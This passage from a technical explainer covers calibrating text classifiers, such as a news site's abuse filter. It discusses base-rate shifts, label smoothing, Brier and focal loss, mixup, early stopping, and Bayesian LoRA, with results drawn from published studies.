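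In Hu's test, calibration varied widely between benchmarks for different kinds of harmful text. Before correction, OLMo's ECE was 3.9 points on one benchmark and 44.6 on another, where it missed 94% of the harmful texts. Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of all seven benchmarks, so a site whose comments resemble only one of them could see a much smaller improvement than the large ones Hu found.

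A change in the base rate calls for a shift. Suppose abuse becomes more or less common, while abusive comments as a group, and acceptable ones as a group, look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds for every comment then change by the same factor, so the corrected logit changes by a constant:

new logit = old logit + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old)),

where π is the share of abusive comments. A developer who calibrates on a balanced set, with as many harmful texts as harmless ones, has to make this adjustment before using the filter on real comments. If 2.5% of real comments are abusive, the shift is −3.66, and a calibrated 95% becomes 33%. No temperature could make that change, because it would have to move the comment across 50%.

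If the site knows the new base rate, it can calculate the shift without new labels for individual comments. Estienne and colleagues report that in earlier work they could fit shifts for prompted models from the class frequencies alone. But the formula fails if the comments within each class also change, as they probably would in an election.

Changes in who writes the comments can cause errors even when overall calibration looks perfect. Suppose that 90% of the comments classified with 95% confidence come from long-standing readers, and the filter is right about 97% of those. The rest come from a group whose slang it handles badly, and it is right about only 77% of them. The site's operators see no problem because overall accuracy is 95%, but confidence is 18 points too high for the second group. If that group grows to half of these comments, overall accuracy falls to 87%, while the corrected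 probabilities remain at 95%.

For a prompted model, the developer can cause the change by editing the prompt. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt and tested four models on three benchmarks. In four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the swap reversed which kind of error was more common. On a set of moral judgments, the share of harmful texts that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A correction fitted with the old prompt would be useless with the new one. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the source of the texts stay the same.

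A correction can still work when the data changes. Rahaman and Thiery calibrated an image ensemble after averaging its members' predictions, then tested it on images with added noise. Its ECE was 1.7 points, compared with 15.1 for the same ensemble without correction. This is only mildly reassuring for text classifiers, because the noisy images were not much harder than the clean ones (65% accuracy, down from about 70%). The ensemble was also underconfident, so the correction raised its confidence. An overconfident text filter needs its confidence lowered, and lowered further on unfamiliar topics.

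The site can check whether its correction still holds by labelling new comments. If the correction holds, the site should find about five mistakes among 100 comments with a corrected confidence of 95%, and it would find 15 or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such checks. Reviewers' routine decisions cover only comments between the two limits, so to check the filter where it acts alone, the site has to label a random sample of the comments it has already published or blocked.

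## Training methods that produce less extreme probabilities

A developer can also change the training to keep the logits from growing so large. A fair test compares such a method with an ordinary classifier that has a fitted temperature, because fitting a temperature takes almost no work. Changing the training is worthwhile if it also improves the classifier's decisions, or if it lowers confidence on unfamiliar texts, where temperature scaling often fails.

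### Softer labels

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others:

target for class k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε/K,

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, K is the number of classes and ε is the smoothing strength, often between 0.01 and 0.1. With two classes and a strength of 0.1, the target for an abusive comment is 95% instead of 100%. The slope of the log loss is the probability minus the target, so it reaches zero at a logit of 2.94, and any larger logit raises the loss.

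Smoothing also introduces its own error. If a share q of similar comments are abusive, the smoothed loss is lowest when the filter predicts a probability of (1 − ε)q + ε/K. When q is 99%, that prediction is 94.1%, so smoothing would make a filter that had not overfitted underconfident. Smoothing helps an overfitted filter because this error partly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting. The amount of smoothing therefore has to suit the task, as Estienne and colleagues found.

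Smoothing gives every comment labelled abusive the same target, however much the raters disagreed. If several people have labelled each comment, the developer can use the share s who called it abusive as the target. The loss is then

L = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is p − s. When three of five raters call a comment abusive, the loss is lowest at 60%, even for a model flexible enough to memorize every comment.

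Vote shares from a few raters are noisy. If 70% of people would call a comment abusive, the share among five raters has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and all five agree 17% of the time, which makes the training target 0 or 1. With only one rater, the target is always 0 or 1. A filter trained on vote shares predicts the share of people who would object to a comment. The developer should not then fit a temperature to majority labels, because that would make the probabilities more extreme again.

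### Brier loss, entropy penalties and focal loss

The Brier score can replace log loss in training. For one comment the loss is (y − p)², and its slope with respect to the logit is 2(p − y)p(1 − p). For an abusive comment that the filter scores at 98%, the slope is −0.0008, compared with −0.02 for log loss. The loss is still lowest at 100% for a comment the filter gets right, but the logit grows about half as fast. Ten times as many training steps add about 1.15 to it instead of 2.3.

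The slope is also small for confident mistakes. If the filter gives an abusive comment a 2% probability of being abusive, the slope is −0.04, compared with −0.98 for log loss. Mislabelled comments therefore do less damage, but the filter learns more slowly from hard comments that it gets badly wrong.

An entropy penalty is an addition to either loss. It subtracts β times the entropy of the prediction, so that undecided predictions lower the loss. With log loss and two classes, the slope for an abusive comment becomes

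dL/dz = (1 − p)(βzp − 1),

which is zero where βzp = 1. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at a logit of 1.28, or 78%. With β = 0.001, it is lowest at a logit of 1,000, which is no limit in practice.

Kim and colleagues tested these losses with RoBERTa on the same three tasks they used for their ensembles. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in points, for training on 10% of the texts.

| Training loss | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
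|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 94.0%, 4.08 | 91.2%, 7.42 | 76.6%, 11.37 |
| Log loss, label smoothing | 93.8%, 3.37 | 91.2%, 6.03 | 76.4%, 11.36 |
| Log loss, entropy penalty | 93.7%, 4.05 | 91.0%, 6.62 | 76.8%, 11.21 |
| Brier loss | 93.2%, 2.69 | 89.5%, 7.15 | 75.7%, 7.21 |
| Brier loss, label smoothing | 93.5%, 2.32 | 91.2%, 5.56 | 75.8%, 6.57 |
| Brier loss, entropy penalty | 93.8%, 2.48 | 90.3%, 5.68 | 76.1%, 6.62 |

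Brier loss lowered the ECE on every task but reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Adding label smoothing or an entropy penalty recovered some of the lost accuracy. On TREC, Brier loss also raised the log loss on test questions slightly, from 0.249 to 0.266, so the probabilities there were not better overall despite the lower ECE.

With all the training texts, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. Brier loss changed accuracy by less than half a point on each task and lowered the log loss from 0.264 to 0.173 on SST-2 and from 0.683 to 0.584 on 20 Newsgroups. On all three tasks, a single model trained with Brier loss had a lower log loss than an ensemble trained in the usual way. Kim and colleagues conclude that such losses improve calibration but reduce accuracy, and that this also holds for BERT. Their BERT results hardly support this, since accuracy with Brier loss was within half a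 point of the baseline and often above it.

The entropy penalty had little effect with log loss because its weight, β, was set to 0.001 after a value of 0.1 reduced accuracy. The same β has more effect with Brier loss, whose slope is so small at high confidence that the penalty outweighs it at a logit of about 6. Adding the penalty to Brier loss lowered the ECE further in five of six comparisons.

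A stronger penalty can work with log loss too. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on separate development texts. Their penalty cut BERT's ECE on 20 Newsgroups from 11.6 points to 6.1 without lowering accuracy. Kim and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy, and their ECE for the same model and task rose from 10.0 to 10.3.

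Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the true class rises:

L = −(1 − p)^γ ln p.

With γ = 2, focal loss gives a text whose correct label is already at 98% only 0.0004 times the weight it would have under plain log loss. Unlike Brier loss, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If 90% of similar comments are abusive, average focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a predicted probability of 69%, and if 99% are, it is lowest at 85%. Like label smoothing, focal loss improves calibration by pulling probabilities toward the middle, but it can pull them too far. Xiao and colleagues recommended it after tests in which this pull probably offset the usual overconfidence.

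### Mixed and altered texts

Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two examples and of their labels:

x′ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j
y′ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Since words can't be averaged, Kim and colleagues blend the lists of numbers that represent two texts near the end of the network. Suppose the filter gives an abusive comment a logit of 8 and an acceptable one a logit of −8. If the output layer is linear and λ is 0.7, the blend has a logit of 3.2, or 96%, but its target is 70%. The loss on this blend would be lowest if the two logits were about 2.1 and −2.1, so mixup penalizes very large logits.

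Text augmentation changes a training text but keeps its label. One method replaces some words with synonyms, and another inserts punctuation marks. Easy data augmentation (EDA) combines synonym replacement with random deletions, swaps and insertions. The table again gives accuracy and ECE with 10% of the training texts.

| Change to the training texts | TREC | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
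| None | 94.0%, 4.08 | 91.2%, 7.42 | 76.6%, 11.37 |
| Synonyms | 94.2%, 3.37 | 90.5%, 7.22 | 76.5%, 10.54 |
| Punctuation | 93.8%, 4.68 | 91.5%, 6.69 | 76.4%, 11.49 |
| EDA | 93.4%, 2.83 | 91.6%, 5.01 | 76.0%, 10.52 |
| Mixup | 94.8%, 2.23 | 90.9%, 6.46 | 76.7%, 11.22 |

EDA and mixup improved calibration most, but neither did much for 20 Newsgroups, where Brier loss had the largest effect. Kim and colleagues found that, in RoBERTa's representations, EDA and mixup generally moved the training examples furthest from the originals and closest to the test texts. EDA can make a label wrong by deleting a word such as "not". When used with the full training set, it lowered accuracy on every task, though by less than 0.3 points.

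The methods can be combined. A single RoBERTa trained on all the texts with Brier loss, an entropy penalty and mixup had an ECE of 5.1 points on 20 Newsgroups, down from 9.5, with the same accuracy. An ensemble of such models had an ECE of 3.7 points. On TREC, the ensemble had a lower log loss than the single model but a higher ECE, 2.8 points compared with 2.0. The ensemble was probably underconfident, as averages of nearly calibrated classifiers tend to be.

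### How much of this a temperature would give

Kim and colleagues compare their methods only with uncorrected models, but Kong and colleagues also compare theirs with temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on development texts. Kong's group fine-tuned BERT on three collections (newsgroup posts, scientific articles and questions from Yahoo) and on a version of each with some classes left out. The table gives averages over these six datasets.

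| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.8% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then a temperature | 79.8% | 5.0 |
| Mixup | 79.9% | 5.6 |
| Label smoothing | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Entropy penalty | 79.9% | 4.5 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 3.5 |

Temperature scaling did about as well as the established training methods. Only the new method was clearly better, and the temperature alone accounts for almost three-quarters of its improvement. The comparison slightly favours the training methods, because the researchers chose those methods' settings by ECE on the development texts, whereas a temperature is normally fitted to log loss. They did not test whether adding a temperature to the other methods would improve them further.

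Some evidence suggests that changing the training method might not improve calibration once a post-hoc correction is applied. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which changing the training loss improved calibration before such a correction but not after it. Estienne and colleagues found the same for label smoothing with LoRA. A developer who plans to fit a temperature should therefore judge the training method by calibration after that step.

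### Early stopping and "Refine, Then Calibrate"

Early stopping usually keeps the version of the classifier with the lowest loss on validation texts. That loss is the sum of calibration error, which temperature scaling can largely remove, and refinement error, which it can't. Berta and colleagues show that the two errors often reach their minimum at different points in training, so the version with the lowest total can be a poor compromise.

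Suppose the news site saves its filter after each of four epochs and tests each saved version on validation comments. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose again that all logits within each epoch have the same size.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Logit size | Validation loss | Loss with the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 2.6 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 4 | 0.258 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 6 | 0.302 | 0.199 |
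| 4 | 94.5% | 8 | 0.440 | 0.213 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the first version, which is calibrated but makes the most mistakes. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after every epoch and compare the losses in the last column, which selects the third version. Dividing its logits by 2.04 then removes its overconfidence.

They also analyse a simple case in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution and the classifier is linear. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the classifier separates the classes, and the vector's length determines how confident the classifier is. When the classes are equally common and symmetric around zero, temperature scaling changes only the length and can remove all the calibration error. In their calculations for logistic regression, choosing the penalty on large weights by refinement instead of total loss lowered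 the final loss by up to 25%.

In the same calculations, calibration reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, but refinement did when a few good features were hidden among many poor ones. Ordinary early stopping would train for too long in the second case, while the proposed rule covers both.

Berta and colleagues trained two networks on three image datasets, ten times each, and three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. Their rule usually gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling, but the results were noisy on small or easy datasets. None of the experiments used text, and they mention fine-tuning large pre-trained models only as a possible use.

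The closest evidence for text comes from Estienne and colleagues, who found that training with LoRA until the training loss stopped falling, then fitting a temperature, worked better than early stopping. This supports training past the minimum of the validation loss, but they did not choose the stopping point by the validation loss measured after temperature scaling. Choosing it that way would be risky with only a few dozen validation texts, because a temperature fitted to so few texts can be far off.

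### Unfamiliar texts

*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* reports that RoBERTa, after three epochs of training to identify paraphrases among Quora questions, had higher average confidence on Wikipedia passages than on the Quora questions. Its average confidence on the passages, which are not question pairs, was close to 100%. Because the task has only two classes, temperature scaling can't make the model less confident about the passages than about the questions.

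Kong and colleagues add two terms to the training loss to deal with familiar and unfamiliar texts separately. The first resembles mixup. It changes a text's input numbers very slightly, in the direction that makes the model's representation more like that of another training text, and moves 10% of the target probability to the other text's class. The second makes a larger change in the direction that raises the loss most, and penalizes confidence on the result. The full loss is

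L = log loss + λ_on R_on + λ_off R_off,

where R_on is the term for the small changes, R_off the term for the large ones, and both weights λ are 1. Finding the changes requires extra passes through the model at every training step.

To test the method, they flagged every prediction below a confidence limit as unfamiliar and averaged the F1 score over limits from 0% to 50%. A perfect score is 100.

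| Unfamiliar texts | BERT | BERT with a temperature | Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, after training on 20 newsgroup topics | 21.7 | 32.6 | 63.9 |
| Posts on five unseen topics, after training on the other 15 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 |

The method recognizes film reviews much better, but still gives most posts on unseen newsgroup topics more than 50% confidence. New subjects on a news site are more like those newsgroup topics than like film reviews. With only the first term and a suitable size of change, the ECE on the 15 familiar topics was 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 with both terms, and accuracy was higher. The second term mainly helps with texts from a very different source.

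*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* tests ways to keep the model close to its pre-trained state. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, but the developer can pull them toward their pre-trained values w₀ instead by adding (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss. Mixout resets randomly chosen weights to their pre-trained values at each training step. A third approach keeps training the model to predict hidden words while it learns the classification task:

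L = classification loss + α × word-prediction loss.

The hidden words can come from the task's own texts or from a pre-training source such as Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia version, the model learns to match the original model's predictions for the hidden words. The table gives the results for RoBERTa after fine-tuning on Quora questions.

| Method | Quora: accuracy | Quora: ECE | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: ECE | Training time |
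|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3% | 2.4 | 86.2% | 10.1 | 1× |
| LoRA | 88.5% | 1.1 | 85.5% | 8.6 | 0.6–1× |
| Decay toward pre-trained weights | 90.0% | 1.3 | 85.3% | 8.0 | 1× |
| Mixout | 89.8% | 1.2 | 83.7% | 5.8 | 2.4× |
| Word prediction, Quora texts | 90.4% | 0.6 | 86.7% | 6.5 | 2× |
| Word prediction, Wikipedia | 90.5% | 0.9 | 86.5% | 1.3 | 2× |

All five methods made the model less accurate on Quora questions, so part of the lower confidence may come from fitting the training texts less closely. That can't explain the difference between the last two rows, where accuracy is almost the same but the ECE on tweets falls from 6.5 points to 1.3. Predicting words in Wikipedia passages also lowered the model's confidence on passages from books, which it had not seen during fine-tuning. The gain was smaller on the commonsense task, where the ECE on unfamiliar passages fell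 from 8.8 points to 5.2, or to 1.6 when label smoothing was added.

These results have no temperature-scaled baseline. The researchers also chose the settings for word prediction using validation texts from both sources, which for the paraphrase task included labelled tweets. A developer with labelled tweets could fit a temperature on them, and the 1.3 points should be compared with the result of doing so. Temperature scaling would not, however, lower the model's confidence on the Wikipedia passages relative to the questions.

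### Bayesian versions of LoRA

Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to the frozen weights. A Bayesian version learns a probability distribution over the added weights instead of a single value for each. To classify a text, it draws several sets of weights from the distribution q and averages their predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n p(y | x, A_n, B_n).

Most versions learn the distribution during training by minimizing

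average log loss over draws from q + KL(q ‖ prior),

where the second term measures how far q has moved from a starting distribution, the prior. The log loss has to be low for many slightly different sets of weights. If a text is classified correctly only with very precise weights, some draws get it wrong, and large logits make those mistakes expensive.

The Bayesian versions of LoRA differ in what they make random. BLoB learns a normal distribution for each entry of A. Laplace-LoRA trains an ordinary adapter first, then estimates how far its weights could move before it fits the training data much worse. *Bayesian-LoRA* draws a small random matrix for each of A and B and expands it to full size. When its developers shrank the randomness almost to zero, accuracy and ECE were practically the same as with ordinary LoRA, as their theory predicts.

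They tested it on six reasoning tasks with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and their baselines include temperature scaling. The results are averages over the tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 75.9% | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| LoRA with a temperature | 75.7% | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 4.8 | 0.57 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 77.6% | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 78.0% | 5.0 | 0.56 |

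*Bayesian-LoRA* reports an ECE reduction of up to 84% relative to uncorrected LoRA. On average, however, temperature scaling alone achieves about 90% of the method's reduction in ECE and 95% of its reduction in log loss. On the two sets of ARC questions, the temperature-scaled model had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA also improves accuracy by two points, which temperature scaling can't do. Some of the calibration gain may come from label smoothing, which the developers used with a strength of 0.1.

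The 84% reduction comes from the small version of WinoGrande, a task with two answer options, where the ECE fell from 30.8 points to 4.9. The Bayesian version's log loss was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a probability of 50%. Ordinary LoRA with temperature scaling scored 0.68. The Bayesian version must therefore have made some mistakes with very high confidence, which the ECE hardly reflects.

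The advantage of *Bayesian-LoRA* over temperature scaling is larger on unfamiliar questions. After training on elementary science questions, the researchers tested the models on computer science, engineering, law and health. The average ECE was 35.5 points for LoRA, 18.2 with temperature scaling and 15.2 for *Bayesian-LoRA*. The log losses were 2.08, 1.41 and 1.28. Giving all four answers the same probability would score 1.39, and only the Bayesian version did better, by a small margin. Temperature scaling also helped little when a 14-billion-weight Qwen model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, a task unlike classification. The ECE was 12.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7 with temperature scaling and 5.8 with the Bayesian method.

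The adapter that Zhang and colleagues train, with components that switch on and off at random, is also a Bayesian version of LoRA. The product BA is a sum of r such components, eight in their experiments:

added weights = Σ_j z_j b_j a_j, with each z_j equal to 0 or 1,

where b_j is a column of B and a_j a row of A. The switching probabilities add only 520 trainable numbers to an adapter with 4.5 million. Learning them worked better than switching off a fixed number of components at random.

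Over the six reasoning tasks, the method's average ECE was 4.1 points, only slightly lower than BLoB's 4.7, and both had an average log loss of 0.43. The method's average accuracy was 85.1%, the same as ordinary LoRA's. The main comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled adapter, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over LoRA could have come from fitting a single temperature.

Bayesian versions also need more computing time. *Bayesian-LoRA* takes 23% longer to train than ordinary LoRA and 2.8 times as long to predict with four draws. A news site would have to make the extra predictions for every comment. It could avoid this by making a single prediction with the average weights, or by using repeated draws only for comments that a faster check has marked as unfamiliar.
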